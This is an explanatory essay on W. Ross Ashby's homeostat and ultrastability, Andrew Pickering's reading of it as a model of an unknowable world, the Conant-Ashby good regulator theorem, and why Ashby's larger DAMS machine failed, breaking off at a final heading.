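# Andrew Pickering on Ross Ashby's Homeostat, Ultrastability and DAMS

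## What was Ashby's homeostat, and how did it adapt?

The homeostat was an electrical machine that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed in March 1948. It had four connected units. When a unit drifted too far from balance, it kept changing its own wiring until the drift stopped. Ashby meant the machine to show how a brain could learn without being told what to do. Newspapers and radio programmes presented it as an artificial brain, and it became a central example in cybernetics, the postwar study of control, feedback and adaptation in machines, animals and organisations. The historian Andrew Pickering has since interpreted it as a model of how to act in a world that nobody can fully know.

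Ashby (1903–1972) took a degree in zoology at Cambridge, trained in medicine in London and spent most of his career in mental hospitals. From 1947 to 1959, according to the catalogue Archives Hub, he was director of research at Barnwood House, a hospital in Gloucester. His theory of the brain began as a private hobby. He started a journal on the subject in 1928, while still a medical student, and kept it until the year he died. By then it filled 7,189 pages (Haug 2016, *The Thinking Machine*).

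Pickering came to Ashby from the history of physics. His earlier books include *Constructing Quarks*, a sociological history of particle physics, and *The Mangle of Practice*, on how scientific work proceeds. In *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), he describes cybernetics as a science of the adaptive brain and follows it through the things its practitioners built. He is openly partisan, and said in a talk that year, *Sketches of Another Future* (2010), that he had "gone native" among the cyberneticians.

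### The kitten and the fire

Ashby set out the full theory behind the homeostat in *Design for a Brain* (1952), which uses one everyday example throughout. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it, dab at it with a paw or stalk it. The grown cat sits where the heat is moderate, moves nearer when the fire burns low and jumps away from a falling coal. Ashby wanted to know what had changed in the animal, and why the change was for the better.

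Ashby ruled out the easy answers to this question. He assumed that the nervous system is ordinary matter and strictly determinate, so that it behaves the same way whenever it returns to the same state. He would not explain an animal's behaviour by its later benefit, since that takes for granted the purposefulness he wanted to explain. Genes could not specify every neural connection either, because by the figures of the day a human being had only about 50,000 genes for 10,000,000,000 neurons. A single nerve cell also cannot be right or wrong by itself. Ashby's example is an engine driver with a hand on the throttle. If the driver crosses to the other side of the cab, bending the elbow opens the throttle instead of closing it, so a nerve signal that was correct before is now a mistake.

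Ashby also needed a measurable definition of "better", and he based it on essential variables, the quantities that an animal must keep within limits to survive. If blood glucose falls below about 0.06 per cent, for example, the tissues starve, and if it rises above about 0.18 per cent, other harm follows. He defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. The cat's behaviour by the fire keeps its skin temperature within limits, while the kitten's does not. Ashby saw a difficulty with this definition, and asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was therefore the better adapted of the two. He had no ready answer, and said that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures.

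A stable system keeps its variables within limits despite disturbances, so the kitten's problem becomes an engineering one. Ashby asked what sort of randomly assembled thermostat could rearrange its own parts until it controlled the temperature.

### Ultrastability

A determinate machine with all its settings fixed follows one course of behaviour from each possible starting state, and Ashby called the complete map of these courses its field. The machine can behave differently from the same state only if a setting changes and gives it a different field. Ashby looked for settings that change as *step-functions*, which stay constant for a time and then jump to a new value. The resistance of a fuse, for example, is low and steady until the fuse blows. The states of the system that set off such a jump are its *critical states*, such as the current at which the fuse blows. The variables that vary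 in the ordinary way, such as the temperature in a thermostat, are the *main variables*.

The step-functions fix the field, which determines how the main variables change. If the main variables reach a critical state, they in turn make a step-function jump to a new value. Ashby called a determinate system *ultrastable* if it contains so many step-functions that their finite number can be ignored.

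Ashby worked through a case with two main variables and a ring of critical states around the region where they should stay. Under the first field, the system drifts outwards until it reaches the ring, where a step-function jumps and a second field replaces the first. The second field carries the system to another point on the ring, and another jump brings in a third. The third field contains a resting point, but the path from the system's current position leads away from it, so the system meets another critical state and a fourth field replaces the third. From there, the fourth field leads inwards to a resting point. The system stops at that point without meeting another critical state, so the fourth field stays in force.

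An unstable field drives the variables to a critical state, where the settings change and a new field replaces it. A stable field lasts because nothing removes it. No part of the system compares the fields or holds a description of the stable one. Ashby compared this process with natural selection. He also admitted that his statement of the principle was slightly loose, because with some ingenuity one can invent fields that are not stable but never lead to a critical state, and the process would keep those as well.

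In an animal, the ring of critical states has to lie between the normal values of the essential variables and the lethal ones, so that the animal changes its behaviour before it dies.

### The machine

On 16 March 1948 Ashby wrote in his journal that the homeostat had worked that evening, after wrong wirings and a burn-out. The index to *Volume 11 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1948) marks the page "Homeostat works", and the University of Illinois Archives also give March 1948. Ashby's daughter Jill, in *Biography*, traces the first design to a journal entry of November 1946. His laboratory assistant, Denis Bannister, joined him only in late 1947, and the two men built the machine in their spare time over about three months, using four control units from Royal Air Force bombers. Two later histories date the homeostat earlier, but Ashby's own dated entry is better evidence than the years they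 give. *An historical essay on cybernetics*, by Asaro, gives 1947, and *History of Computer Art*, by Dreher, gives 1946/47, which fit the design but not the working machine.

Each of the four units had a pivoted magnet on top, and the magnet's angle from its central position was the quantity to be kept within limits. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage the wire picked up depended on the magnet's position. A valve (vacuum tube) converted this voltage into an output current that was zero at the centre and roughly proportional to the deviation. Each unit sent its output to the other three and back to itself, so each received four currents, which ran through coils around its magnet and turned it. Before reaching its coil, each current passed through a commutator, which set its direction, and a potentiometer, which set how much of it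 got through.

Write x₁ to x₄ for the four deviations. If the water damps the magnets heavily enough, the motion of the first is approximately

dx₁/dt = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + a₁₄x₄

and the other three follow equations of the same form. A commutator gives each coefficient its sign and a potentiometer gives it its size, which makes sixteen coefficients and thirty-two controls. Some combinations bring all four magnets back to the centre after a push. Others produce a runaway, in which the magnets swing outwards faster and faster. No single coefficient decides which, for the same reason that no single nerve signal is correct for the engine driver.

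Ashby made this ordinary feedback device ultrastable by letting it change some of its own settings. He gave each unit a uniselector, a stepping switch with 25 positions, which could take over from the hand controls. Each position put a different preset component in the path of a current, and Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers. The four uniselectors together had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swung to about 45 degrees from the centre, its unit's output grew strong enough to close a relay. While the relay was closed, the uniselector moved from one position to the next at regular intervals. Once the magnet came back inside the limit, the relay opened and the uniselector stayed where it was.

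The magnets are the main variables, the values on the uniselectors are the step-functions, and the 45-degree deviations are the critical states. In Ashby's circuit, a smaller deviation caused no switching, so ordinary feedback could correct it. Haug instead describes the machine as running through its table for as long as the output was not zero. Pickering calls each unit a homeostat, so his "multi-homeostat" arrangement is what Ashby called the homeostat.

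### The trials

The simplest trial used one unit, with its output fed back to its own magnet through the uniselector. The equation reduces to dx/dt = ax, and the unit is stable if a is negative. The unit was stable at first, and the magnet returned promptly when Ashby pushed it aside. He then reversed the polarity of the connection. The magnet swung away from the centre and crossed the limit, the uniselector moved one place, and the new value happened to make the unit stable. When Ashby reversed the polarity a second time, three successive uniselector positions failed before the fourth brought the magnet back to the centre.

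This is a modest feat, since only the sign of one number had to be right. The trial with two units is more informative. Ashby controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, and a uniselector controlled the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. When he reversed his connection, both magnets became unstable, and the first new uniselector setting restored stability. The pen tracing shows that an upward push on magnet 2 moved magnet 1 up before the reversal and down after stability returned. The uniselector had reversed its half of the loop, which compensated for Ashby's reversal of the other half. When he reversed his connection again, stability returned after three changes of setting.

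Ashby had both kinds of disturbance in mind when he built the machine. To test it with one he had not planned for, he took three connected units in a stable state and joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could only move together. This made the system unstable, and the uniselectors stepped on until they reached a setting that was stable with the fibre in place. When Ashby gently removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because the new setting depended on the constraint, and it could not return to the earlier setting because it had not stored it.

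Ashby also trained the homeostat. With three units connected, he pushed magnet 1 and watched magnet 2. If magnet 2 moved the same way, he punished the machine by forcing magnet 3 past its limit. After two punishments, magnet 2 moved the opposite way, and it did so again in later tests. Ashby considered himself part of the feedback loop while he followed this rule.

The homeostat's search is usually called random, and it was random in the sense that the order of the settings was unrelated to the problem they had to correct. This fits Ashby's definition of trial and error, in which each trial is unrelated to the one before it, "nor better than it, but only different". Chance entered only once, when Ashby copied numbers from a table and wired them in. After that, each uniselector stepped through a fixed series of positions. The angles of the four magnets and the positions of the four uniselectors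 determined everything the machine would do next, so it would always do the same thing from the same eight values.

Someone who watched only the magnets would see the same position lead to different movements at different times, and might well call the change spontaneous. Ashby thought this settled an old dispute about living things. In his view, an organism is determinate when all its variables are considered, but capable of spontaneous change when only the visible ones are.

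### An autopilot connected in reverse

Ashby's best illustration of the difference between stability and ultrastability is an aeroplane's autopilot, which keeps the wings level. When the plane rolls to the right, the autopilot moves the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings, to roll it back to the left. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, a small roll to the right makes the autopilot roll the plane further to the right. The larger error brings a larger correction in the wrong direction, and this continues, in Ashby's phrase, "to the very end".

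Suppose a homeostat, with a gyroscope to sense the roll, replaced the wrongly connected autopilot. Ashby granted that the machine was not well suited to the job, but in principle it would work. At first it too would make the roll worse. The growing roll would then bring the homeostat to a critical state, and its settings would begin to change. Once it reached a setting that happened to oppose the roll, the plane would return to level, and from then on the homeostat would correct disturbances as a properly connected autopilot does. This assumes that the homeostat reaches its critical state well before the plane rolls too far for anyone to save it, the same condition that Ashby laid down for animals.

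A household thermostat corrects errors of temperature, and in that limited sense it seeks a goal, but like the autopilot it cannot correct an error in its own construction. Ashby listed six relations that its designer has to get right, from the way the heat-sensitive capsule swells to the effect of the flame on the capsule. Once five of them are fixed, the sixth determines whether the thermostat holds the temperature steady or drives it away from the target. The homeostat has the same kind of quick, continuous feedback, in the currents that pull its magnets back to the centre. It also has a second kind, which changes the connections themselves in jumps, and only when the first kind has failed.

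To make an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables stable, a designer must adjust at least a thousand settings correctly. Ashby estimated that an ultrastable system of the same size needs only about six specifications. Ultrastability saves design work but not time, and the time that large systems need to stabilize later caused trouble for his bigger machine, DAMS.

### Back to the kitten

The homeostat shows that a determinate machine can pass from bad behaviour to good without being told which behaviour is good. Ashby went further and claimed that kittens do this in the same way, writing that the organism "must be ultrastable".

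Ashby argued that animals contain variables that behave as step-functions. In his example, a pharmacologist finds that a drug slows a frog's heart in every test one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning. Because the results were consistent within each period, some variable must have held one value throughout the first day and another throughout the next morning, so it behaved as a step-function. By the same reasoning, an animal that regularly did one thing and now regularly does another must also contain such variables. This part of the argument is hard to fault if one accepts determinism.

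It does not show, however, that the step-functions change blindly, or that they change only when an essential variable is in danger. For that, Ashby openly postulated that the animal adapts by trial and error as he defined it. A kitten that used what went wrong in its first attempt to guide its second would still contain step-functions, but it would not be searching as the homeostat did.

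## What does Pickering think the homeostat shows about brains and the world?

Ashby built the homeostat to explain how a kitten learns to sit at the right distance from a fire, but Pickering draws a much wider conclusion from it. In his view, a brain is primarily an organ for acting and adapting, and the homeostat adapted without representing its surroundings. He therefore sees several homeostats wired together as a small working model of a world whose parts adjust to one another without representing one another.

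### An acting machine

Pickering sees the brain as performative, meaning that it deals with the world by acting on it and reacting to what comes back. He found this view in an article that Ashby published in 1948. To the biologist, Ashby wrote, the brain "is not a thinking machine, it is an acting machine", which gets information and then does something about it. Pickering contrasts this with the familiar, representational view, in which the brain is an organ of knowledge that holds memories, stories and pictures of the world. The special job of a performative brain is to help its owner survive in situations it has never met before. Pickering grants that knowledge helps with this too, but he puts action first.

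The homeostat fits this account because each unit received currents from the other three but had no record of how they were wired and no way to predict what they would do. In a 2022 interview (The Santiago Boys' *Andy Pickering*), Pickering contrasted the machine with a conventional robot, which forms a representation of the world and uses it to work out its actions. He said the homeostat had no representations inside it.

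### Ontological theatre

Pickering (2006), in *The Science of the Unknowable*, made the homeostat the emblem of a world that nobody can know completely. An orrery, the clockwork model of the solar system, presents the opposite view, a world with a definite structure that people can learn and predict. Pickering uses the term "ontological theatre" for objects that act out an ontology, an account of what sort of things the world contains and how they behave.

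Each unit of the homeostat has the other three as its environment. When one unit changes its wiring, it alters the conditions to which the others are adapting, so they may have to change too. All four can still come to rest together. Pickering takes the world to be like this, full of systems that act on one another and search for ways to adapt to whatever happens.

He calls these "exceedingly complex systems", a term he took from Stafford Beer, the founder of management cybernetics. Pickering recounts that Beer's first book, published in 1959, sorted systems into three classes. Billiards and penny tossing were simple, and planetary systems and digital computers were complex. Beer's only examples of exceedingly complex systems were the economy, the brain and the company. Such systems are either too complicated to understand fully or change so continually that knowledge of them goes out of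 date. Pickering describes physicists as assuming a fixed structure and trying to spell it out, whereas cybernetics was a science of getting along with systems that nobody will ever fully understand. He calls it a "science of the unknowable" and admits that the phrase sounds like a contradiction.

Stored information about the past is of limited use in such a world because it cannot prepare anyone for something new. Beer complained that most enterprises drive flat out with their eyes on the rear-view mirror. The homeostat used no record of the past and responded only to the currents reaching it at that moment.

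### The dance of agency

Pickering had worked out much of this before he studied cybernetics. One of the main cases in *The Mangle of Practice* (1995) is a series of experiments, from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s, in which physicists looked for free quarks. Quarks are the constituents of protons and neutrons, and a free one would be detectable by its electric charge, a third the size of the electron's. The physicists floated grains of graphite, and later small steel cylinders, in a magnetic field. They applied an electric field from the side and inferred the charge from how the sample moved.

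The samples repeatedly moved in ways that the physicists' theory of their own instrument did not allow. Early on, the physicists got credible results by moving the electric plates further apart, although in theory the plates should have been as close together as possible. Pickering (2024) returns to the case in *What Is Agency?* and describes a repeated exchange in which the physicists set up the apparatus, watched what it did, altered it and watched again, changing both their ideas and their equipment along the way. He calls this the mangle of practice, or the dance of agency. "Agency" here means only doing something and doesn't require wants, so a grain of graphite has it.

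The homeostat performed the same dance without people. While the uniselectors were stepping, each unit acted on the others and changed in response to them. Once the currents had died away, the dance became what Pickering calls a choreography, a regular loop like that of a working thermostat. He had to read physics "against the grain" to find the dance there, because physicists do not describe their work this way, whereas cybernetic machines show it openly. This explains why the homeostat appealed to him so strongly, but it is also a reason for caution, since he already had the theory when he came to Ashby.

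Pickering's language of exploration is one sign of strain. He says that a thermostat responds to its environment but a homeostat "interrogates it". Yet a unit in Ashby's circuit tried nothing while it was in balance. Grey Walter, a fellow cybernetician who built small mobile robots, mocked the machine as *Machina sopora*, the sleepy machine. In 2006 Pickering called it "a device for staying the same", but by 2022 he was telling The Santiago Boys that it experimented "productively and in a future-forward way". The earlier description fits the circuit better. Unlike the quark hunters, who altered their apparatus to find something out, the homeostat altered itself only when something had gone wrong.

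### Who adapts to whom

A homeostat unit could run with its uniselector free to step or with its wiring fixed, and Pickering reports that Ashby considered both of the arrangements this allows. In the symmetric arrangement, all the units are free to change and adapt to one another. In the asymmetric arrangement, one unit stays fixed and the rest must change until they are stable with it. Two of Ashby's trials resemble the asymmetric arrangement. In the trial with two units, the connection he set by hand stayed fixed while the uniselector adapted to it. When he trained the machine by punishing it, he followed a fixed rule, so he was the part that did not change.

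Pickering treats the arrangements as models of how people deal with one another, and uses the asymmetric one to criticise Ashby's psychiatry. He says Ashby thought the doctor should stand firm while the patient went through one forced reconfiguration after another, until the patient seemed roughly normal. As evidence, Pickering cites Ashby's November 1958 journal entry on "Blitz therapy", in which the patient would take LSD, be hypnotised while under the drug, and then receive electroconvulsive therapy while under hypnosis. In the journal's index on ashby.info, the headings for that page and the one before it include "Blitz-therapy" and "Treatment a form of war".

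Pickering argues that cybernetics of this kind could serve as an ideology for the power that doctors already held over patients. He prefers the Scottish psychiatrist R. D. Laing, who treated both psychiatrists and patients as adaptive systems in his therapeutic experiments in the 1960s. Pickering considers Laing "more cybernetic" than Ashby in this respect.

The journal entry is good evidence of what Ashby was willing to imagine, but it does not establish that he treated anyone this way. The homeostat did not give rise to harsh treatment either, because shock therapies and lobotomy were already in use in the 1930s. Ashby's last three empirical papers on psychiatry, from 1959 to 1961, reported drug trials and offered no cybernetic explanation of how the drugs worked. The criticism is strongest when applied to the theory, because ultrastability gives no reason why the patient should adapt and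 the doctor should not. Ashby must have brought that assumption from the hospital.

Ashby thought more symmetrically about social planning. He imagined planners and the people they plan for, whom Pickering calls "plannees", adjusting to each other in turn. Pickering makes this the model for his own politics. His main example is Beer's design for organisations, in which senior and junior levels exchange proposals and counterproposals, and each can veto the other, until they reach something they all accept. A plan is then part of the exchange and remains open to revision.

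However, a symmetric arrangement is not necessarily fair. If one homeostat unit had a much wider limit than its neighbours, they would do most of the adapting, even though all the units were free to change. The interviewer for The Santiago Boys raised a related worry when he asked whether cybernetics needs some standard of right and wrong, since companies that pollute are also acting in the world and might use cybernetic methods to get round the law. Pickering was "not so sure", and answered that the political value of cybernetics lies in the many new ways of organising that it opens up. That does not meet the objection. Ashby had run into the same problem, that a system can be stable without being good, with the soldier who killed Archimedes.

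### A determinate machine with a fixed stock of settings

Ashby was a determinist who wanted a mathematical theory of the brain, and his writing does not read like a description of a world of endless surprise. In a passage reproduced on the web page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, he concludes that genes can provide a mechanism that "will inevitably tend to adapt" to whatever environment acts on it.

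Determinism alone does not refute Pickering, though, because his view does not require chance, only that nobody can tell what a system will do without letting it run. Cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple fixed rules, are among his favourite examples of unpredictable change. He calls some of them the simplest instances he knows of Beer's exceedingly complex systems.

The four-unit homeostat is a weak example even by this standard. The magnets all return to the centre if every eigenvalue of the four-by-four table of coefficients in its equations has a negative real part. (Each eigenvalue gives the rate at which one pattern of deviations grows or dies away.) Anyone who knows the wiring can check this for any combination of settings, so the units were not unknowable to Ashby, even if they were unknowable to one another. The homeostat therefore illustrates unknowability only for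 a spectator who takes the position of one of the units. Beer also classified all exceedingly complex systems as probabilistic, which would exclude a determinate machine.

Pickering concedes part of this in a note to *What Is Agency?*, where he calls the machine's limited stock of settings "a sawn-off version of emergence", which points towards an open-ended search without achieving one. If none of the settings Ashby had wired in was stable, the uniselectors would keep stepping indefinitely. Ashby later generalised this restriction in his law of requisite variety, by which a regulator can cancel disturbances only to the extent that it has enough different responses.

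Ashby also chose the limit of 45 degrees, which raises the question of whose purpose the machine served. The philosopher Daniel Nicholson argues that organisms have purposes of their own, while machines have only purposes given from outside. Pickering replies that denying thermostats and homeostats intrinsic purposes seems forced. Šekrst's argument in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) could support him. She holds that essential variables give a system internal norms, because crossing a limit sets off a reorganisation from within. But she is writing about fungi, and a fungus dies if it fails to keep its essential variables within limits, whereas a homeostat whose magnet stayed past 45 degrees would just keep switching to new settings. Nicholson's distinction seems right in this case.

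### Must a good regulator be a model?

In 1970, Ashby and Roger Conant proved a theorem that seems to contradict Pickering outright. Their paper was called *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the title is literally true, a machine that adapts well must contain a model of its environment, and Pickering says the homeostat had none.

The theorem concerns a system that takes various states s with fixed probabilities. A regulator meets each state with a response r, which it may choose partly at random, and the state and the response together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby measured success by how little the outcomes vary, using the entropy

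H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero if the outcome is always the same. A regulator is optimal if it makes this quantity as small as possible, and the theorem covers the simplest of the optimal regulators, the one with no needless variety in its responses. For that regulator, the response is a function of the state: r = h(s).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to a state in a way that leads to outcome z and sometimes in a way that leads to a different outcome z′, and that z is at least as probable overall as z′. Always giving the first response in that state would shift probability from z′ to z and lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them without raising the entropy.

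This function h is all that "model" means in the theorem. In a greenhouse, for example, opening a vent might give the right temperature in hot and warm weather, and a heater might give it in cold weather. The simplest optimal regulator would then open the vent when it is hot or warm and light the heater when it is cold. It would be a "model" of the weather that does not distinguish hot from warm. If a single response worked in all weathers, a regulator that never varied would also qualify. A regulator that always killed the plants would qualify too, because the theorem's criterion is uniform outcomes, whether good or bad.

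The homeostat does not meet the conditions. It is not optimal while it is searching, and it stops at the first setting that keeps the magnets within their limits, which may not be the best one. Even for a regulator that does meet the conditions, the theorem requires only a correspondence between the system's states and the regulator's responses. An observer could write that correspondence down, but the regulator need not contain or consult a description of the system. The theorem is therefore compatible with Pickering's claim that the homeostat adapted without a picture of its surroundings.

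Conant and Ashby's theorem fits less well with Pickering's portrait of Ashby. They drew the corollary that a living brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment. This goes beyond their proof, which does not cover learning. But it is evidence of what Ashby believed by 1970, and it counts against treating him as a champion of brains that work without models.

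A subtler objection is that the homeostat itself may have contained a crude representation of its environment. In the two-unit trial, someone who knew the circuit could have told from the uniselector's setting which way round Ashby had put his own connection. Šekrst answers this kind of objection by arguing that a change left by past events can steer later behaviour without any part of the system corresponding to a model of the world. This fairly describes the homeostat, because nothing in it used the setting to predict anything. But the setting still corresponded to Ashby's connection, so whether it was a representation depends largely on how strictly one defines the word.

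Pickering does leave a place for models. In *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene*, Pickering (2025) describes how engineers at the Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River release artificial floods to rebuild sandbanks downstream, monitor each flood and adjust the next. He regards their scientific models as revisable guides that are better than nothing. He writes that the engineers act "just like Ashby's homeostats", but the likeness is limited because they cope with an unpredictable river by remembering and modelling, which the homeostat could not do. They learned, for example, to time their floods for periods when two other rivers were carrying extra sediment.

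### The reviewers and Pickering's concession

A reviewer of *The Cybernetic Brain* in boundary 2 online counts the performative character of cybernetics among Pickering's key insights. The reviewer also finds it peculiar that an offshoot of behaviourism, the psychology of stimulus and response, inspired a counterculture devoted to freedom and experiment. The training trial supports the link to behaviourism, since Ashby changed the homeostat's behaviour by punishing it.

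The reviewer in *Cybernetics in Action* admires the book but is not persuaded by its strict opposition between representing and performing. The reviewer argues that there is rationality in doing, and that an interest in theory need not reduce the world to abstractions. Computing is the hardest case for the opposition, because a program is both a notation and something that runs, and the book contains notably little about computer science. The reviewer also finds the ontology vague. Pickering writes that cybernetics prefers doing to knowing, but he explains less about how doing changes what exists. Both complaints apply to his account of the homeostat. Ashby specified the machine in equations before and after it ran, and moving from "these units do not know one another" to "the world is unknowable" requires an argument beyond the machine itself.

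In *Pickering's Cybernetics*, a talk at a Cybernetics Society meeting, Pickering (2025) conceded that his story is not explicit in any cybernetician's writings. He said that none of those he studied even used the word "ontology", though Beer came close with his exceedingly complex systems. He now thinks it was a mistake to look for the common essence of their work, and says that in retrospect he "made up" a story that covered only some of it. Three years earlier, he had told The Santiago Boys that Beer and Ashby both emphasised that we cannot fully know the world. Beer's definition of exceedingly complex systems supports that statement, but for Ashby, Pickering relies mainly on the machine and on what he sees in it.

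Pickering still defends the story, arguing that it goes deeper than the writings he drew it from, links projects in robotics, psychiatry, management and the arts as parts of a single paradigm, and suggests new projects. The links and the new projects are reasons to find the story useful, and a reader can accept them while doubting that Ashby saw the world this way. The claim to greater depth is harder to assess because Pickering does not say what in Ashby's writings would count against it.

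## Why did Ashby's larger machine, DAMS, fail?

A bigger version of Ashby's four-unit homeostat would not have made a brain, because it would have taken impossibly long to find a stable setting and would have lost each setting when it found the next. Ashby planned DAMS, the Dispersive and Multistable System, to overcome both limits. He worked on it on and off during the 1950s but never got the artificial brain he wanted. Judging by his later notes, DAMS failed mainly because he had no way to correct the parts responsible for an error without also upsetting parts that already worked.

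### Time and forgetting

Suppose a machine has 100 parts, and each part makes one trial a second with an even chance of being right. If the machine can stop only when all 100 are right in the same second, each trial succeeds with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰. The average wait is 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or about 4 × 10²² years. If the parts can settle one after another, each takes two seconds on average and the whole machine takes 200. If they all search at once and each stops as soon as it is right, about half of the remaining parts drop out every second. The average time until the last one stops is

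Σ [1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)¹⁰⁰], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

which comes to about 8 seconds.

Ashby made the same comparison for 1,000 variables. He gave the wait as about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries if all of them had to succeed at once, and 8 minutes if they could succeed in sequence. His own formula gives 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes, for the second figure, but the error hardly affects the comparison. The homeostat needed all its units to succeed at once because every unit acted on every other, so a unit could lose a good setting when a neighbour changed.

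Ashby wanted the homeostat to copy the living brain, so he thought it was a better copy if it failed where animals fail. For example, if one position of the magnets had released a powerful spring, the homeostat would have moved into that position without any warning. Similarly, a pike chasing minnows will swim into a sheet of clear glass.

Animals retain earlier adaptations much better than the homeostat did. If the machine adapted to one environment, then to a second, and was then returned to the first, it had to adapt from scratch, whereas a child who learns two times three still remembers two times two.

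Ashby found a partial solution by switching the homeostat back and forth between two environments. It rejected any setting that suited only one of them and kept the first that suited both. This works for a few environments, but each added environment makes a suitable setting rarer. If a setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and finding a setting for one environment takes a second, then finding one that suits three takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries.

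### The dispute at the Macy conference

Ashby presented the homeostat in 1952 at the ninth Macy conference, one of the American meetings where cybernetics took shape. Julian Bigelow, the chief engineer of John von Neumann's computer at Princeton, asked why finding a solution should count as learning. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, quotes part of the exchange. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch asked Bigelow whether Claude Shannon's mechanical mouse, which found its way through a maze, was a learning device. Bigelow said it surely was. McCulloch replied that the homeostat learned in the same sense, since the mouse learned to run one maze.

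In his answer, McCulloch kept the word "learning" but admitted the limit. The homeostat kept a new response after Ashby punished it, but only until something forced it to change again. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two founders of artificial intelligence, were harsher in 1969 and found it hard to speak of learning in a machine that "so relentlessly ignores its experience".

Bigelow also insisted, according to a journal entry that Malapi-Nelson quotes, that random searching was no better than systematic searching. Ashby's reply is in *Volume 15 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1951), which runs into 1952. He noted that if there are more than 10¹⁵ possibilities, a supposedly systematic search is random for the portion it covers. At one trial a second, 10¹⁵ trials would take some 32 million years, so any search would cover only a small sample, and the order of the trials would make little difference.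 Ashby's reply leaves open whether a machine could use its failures to choose better trials, which neither random nor systematic searching does.

### Parts that are only sometimes connected

The simplest way to speed up adaptation is to divide the machine into many small, unconnected ultrastable systems, so that each can settle without disturbing the rest. Sea anemones work partly like this. In an experiment that Ashby cites, the zoologist G. Parker placed meat and filter paper soaked in meat juice alternately on one side of an anemone's mouth. After eight or ten trials, that side refused the paper, but the other side still accepted it and had to learn separately.

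However, a brain whose parts were always separate could not coordinate anything. A driver must be able to change gear without swerving, so steering and gear-changing have to be independent most of the time. But on a sharp corner, the driver has to slow down, change gear and steer together. Ashby therefore wanted the connections between parts to come and go.

He got them from *part-functions*, variables that stay constant for some periods and vary during others, like the pressure on a brake pedal during a journey. While a variable is constant, it passes on no changes. Ashby proved that two parts of a determinate system are independent exactly when everything between them is constant, which he called a "wall of constancies". Thresholds can create such walls, because a variable that responds to another only above a certain level stays constant whenever the other is below that level.

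In a system of part-functions, different stimuli set different variables moving, which Ashby called *dispersion*. The lens of the eye produces dispersion by sending light from different places to different cells of the retina. A *multistable* system adds adaptation. It consists of many ultrastable systems joined through main variables that are all part-functions. Each subsystem has its own step-functions, which change only when its own main variables reach a critical state.

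Having only some variables active at a time reduces the search. Ashby showed that a system with only *k* variables active on average is about as hard to stabilise as an ordinary system of *k* variables. If only ten of 100 parts are active at a time, the odds against a good setting fall from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one. Limiting activity can also keep the machine from forgetting its first reaction when it learns a second. For this to work, a wall of constancies must, while the machine performs the first reaction, separate the variables taking part from every step-function that changed when it learned the second.

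Ashby demonstrated temporary connections with three units of the homeostat. He put bars across the water troughs of units 2 and 3 so that unit 1 interacted with unit 2 when its magnet was on one side of the centre, and with unit 3 when it was on the other. The first uniselector position made units 1 and 2 stable together but not units 1 and 3. The second did the reverse, the third also failed, and the fourth made both pairs stable. The trial shows that parts can adapt to one another even if they interact only from time to time. It does not show that they can retain earlier adaptations, since the machine discarded the setting that worked for units 1 and 2 to find one that worked for both pairs.

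The theory also did not guarantee the necessary walls. Ashby assumed that dispersion in the brain is largely random, and he saw that this would sometimes send unrelated reactions through the same variables. New learning would then damage old learning, and the system might seem "doomed to fall into chaos".

Ashby replied that people suffer from the same interference. In one experiment, those who rested for half an hour after a lesson recalled 56 per cent of it, while those who spent the time learning something else recalled 26 per cent. He also pointed out that natural selection has coordinated the spinal reflexes by blind trial, and that a person makes an enormous number of trials while growing up. But he admitted that he had no rigorous proof that ultrastability could coordinate so many parts, and he needed a machine to find out.

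### The machine in the journal

Ashby wrote that he had been looking for a suitable form for his next machine ever since he built the homeostat. He considered several designs, but they became too complicated for him to work out from the plan how the machine would perform. Then it occurred to him that, by his own theory, the design's details should not matter. In the entry that Malapi-Nelson reproduces, he resolved to "throw the design to the winds, join all at random, and trust".

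Ashby built DAMS from valves and neon lamps. A neon lamp conducts only once the voltage across it passes a threshold, so it can block a connection until enough activity arrives to open it. The lamps could therefore supply the part-functions that the theory required. Ashby (1950), in *Volume 13 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, was already working out how the equations changed when a lamp lit.

When DAMS had just ten valves, Ashby wrote that it had "proved exceedingly difficult to understand". His card index to the project, *Other Index 4*, from the Estate of W. Ross Ashby, records his later work. He altered DAMS to give it more resting states (states it would stay in if left alone), listed its properties at twenty variables, took it apart to make it more uniform and tried various patterns of connection. The machine eventually had 100 valves. Late in 1951 he concluded that DAMS was too small to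 show multistability.

Ashby neglected DAMS from March 1953 until August 1956. According to the Estate of W. Ross Ashby's *Personal Notes*, the journal page on which he took it up again also contains his programme for the next ten years. Some time after February 1957 he decided to make a second version, and the Estate of W. Ross Ashby's *Other Index 4½* lists his ideas for it. He thought relays could do everything he needed, and he wanted to invent a game to demonstrate the machine's strengths.

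About 300 journal pages after that decision, Ashby considered whether to build a new model for demonstration. In his summary, transcribed by the Estate of W. Ross Ashby, he recommends small specialist machines, "each devised to show one fact with perfect clarity". This approach was very different from joining everything at random and trusting the result.

### Did it never settle?

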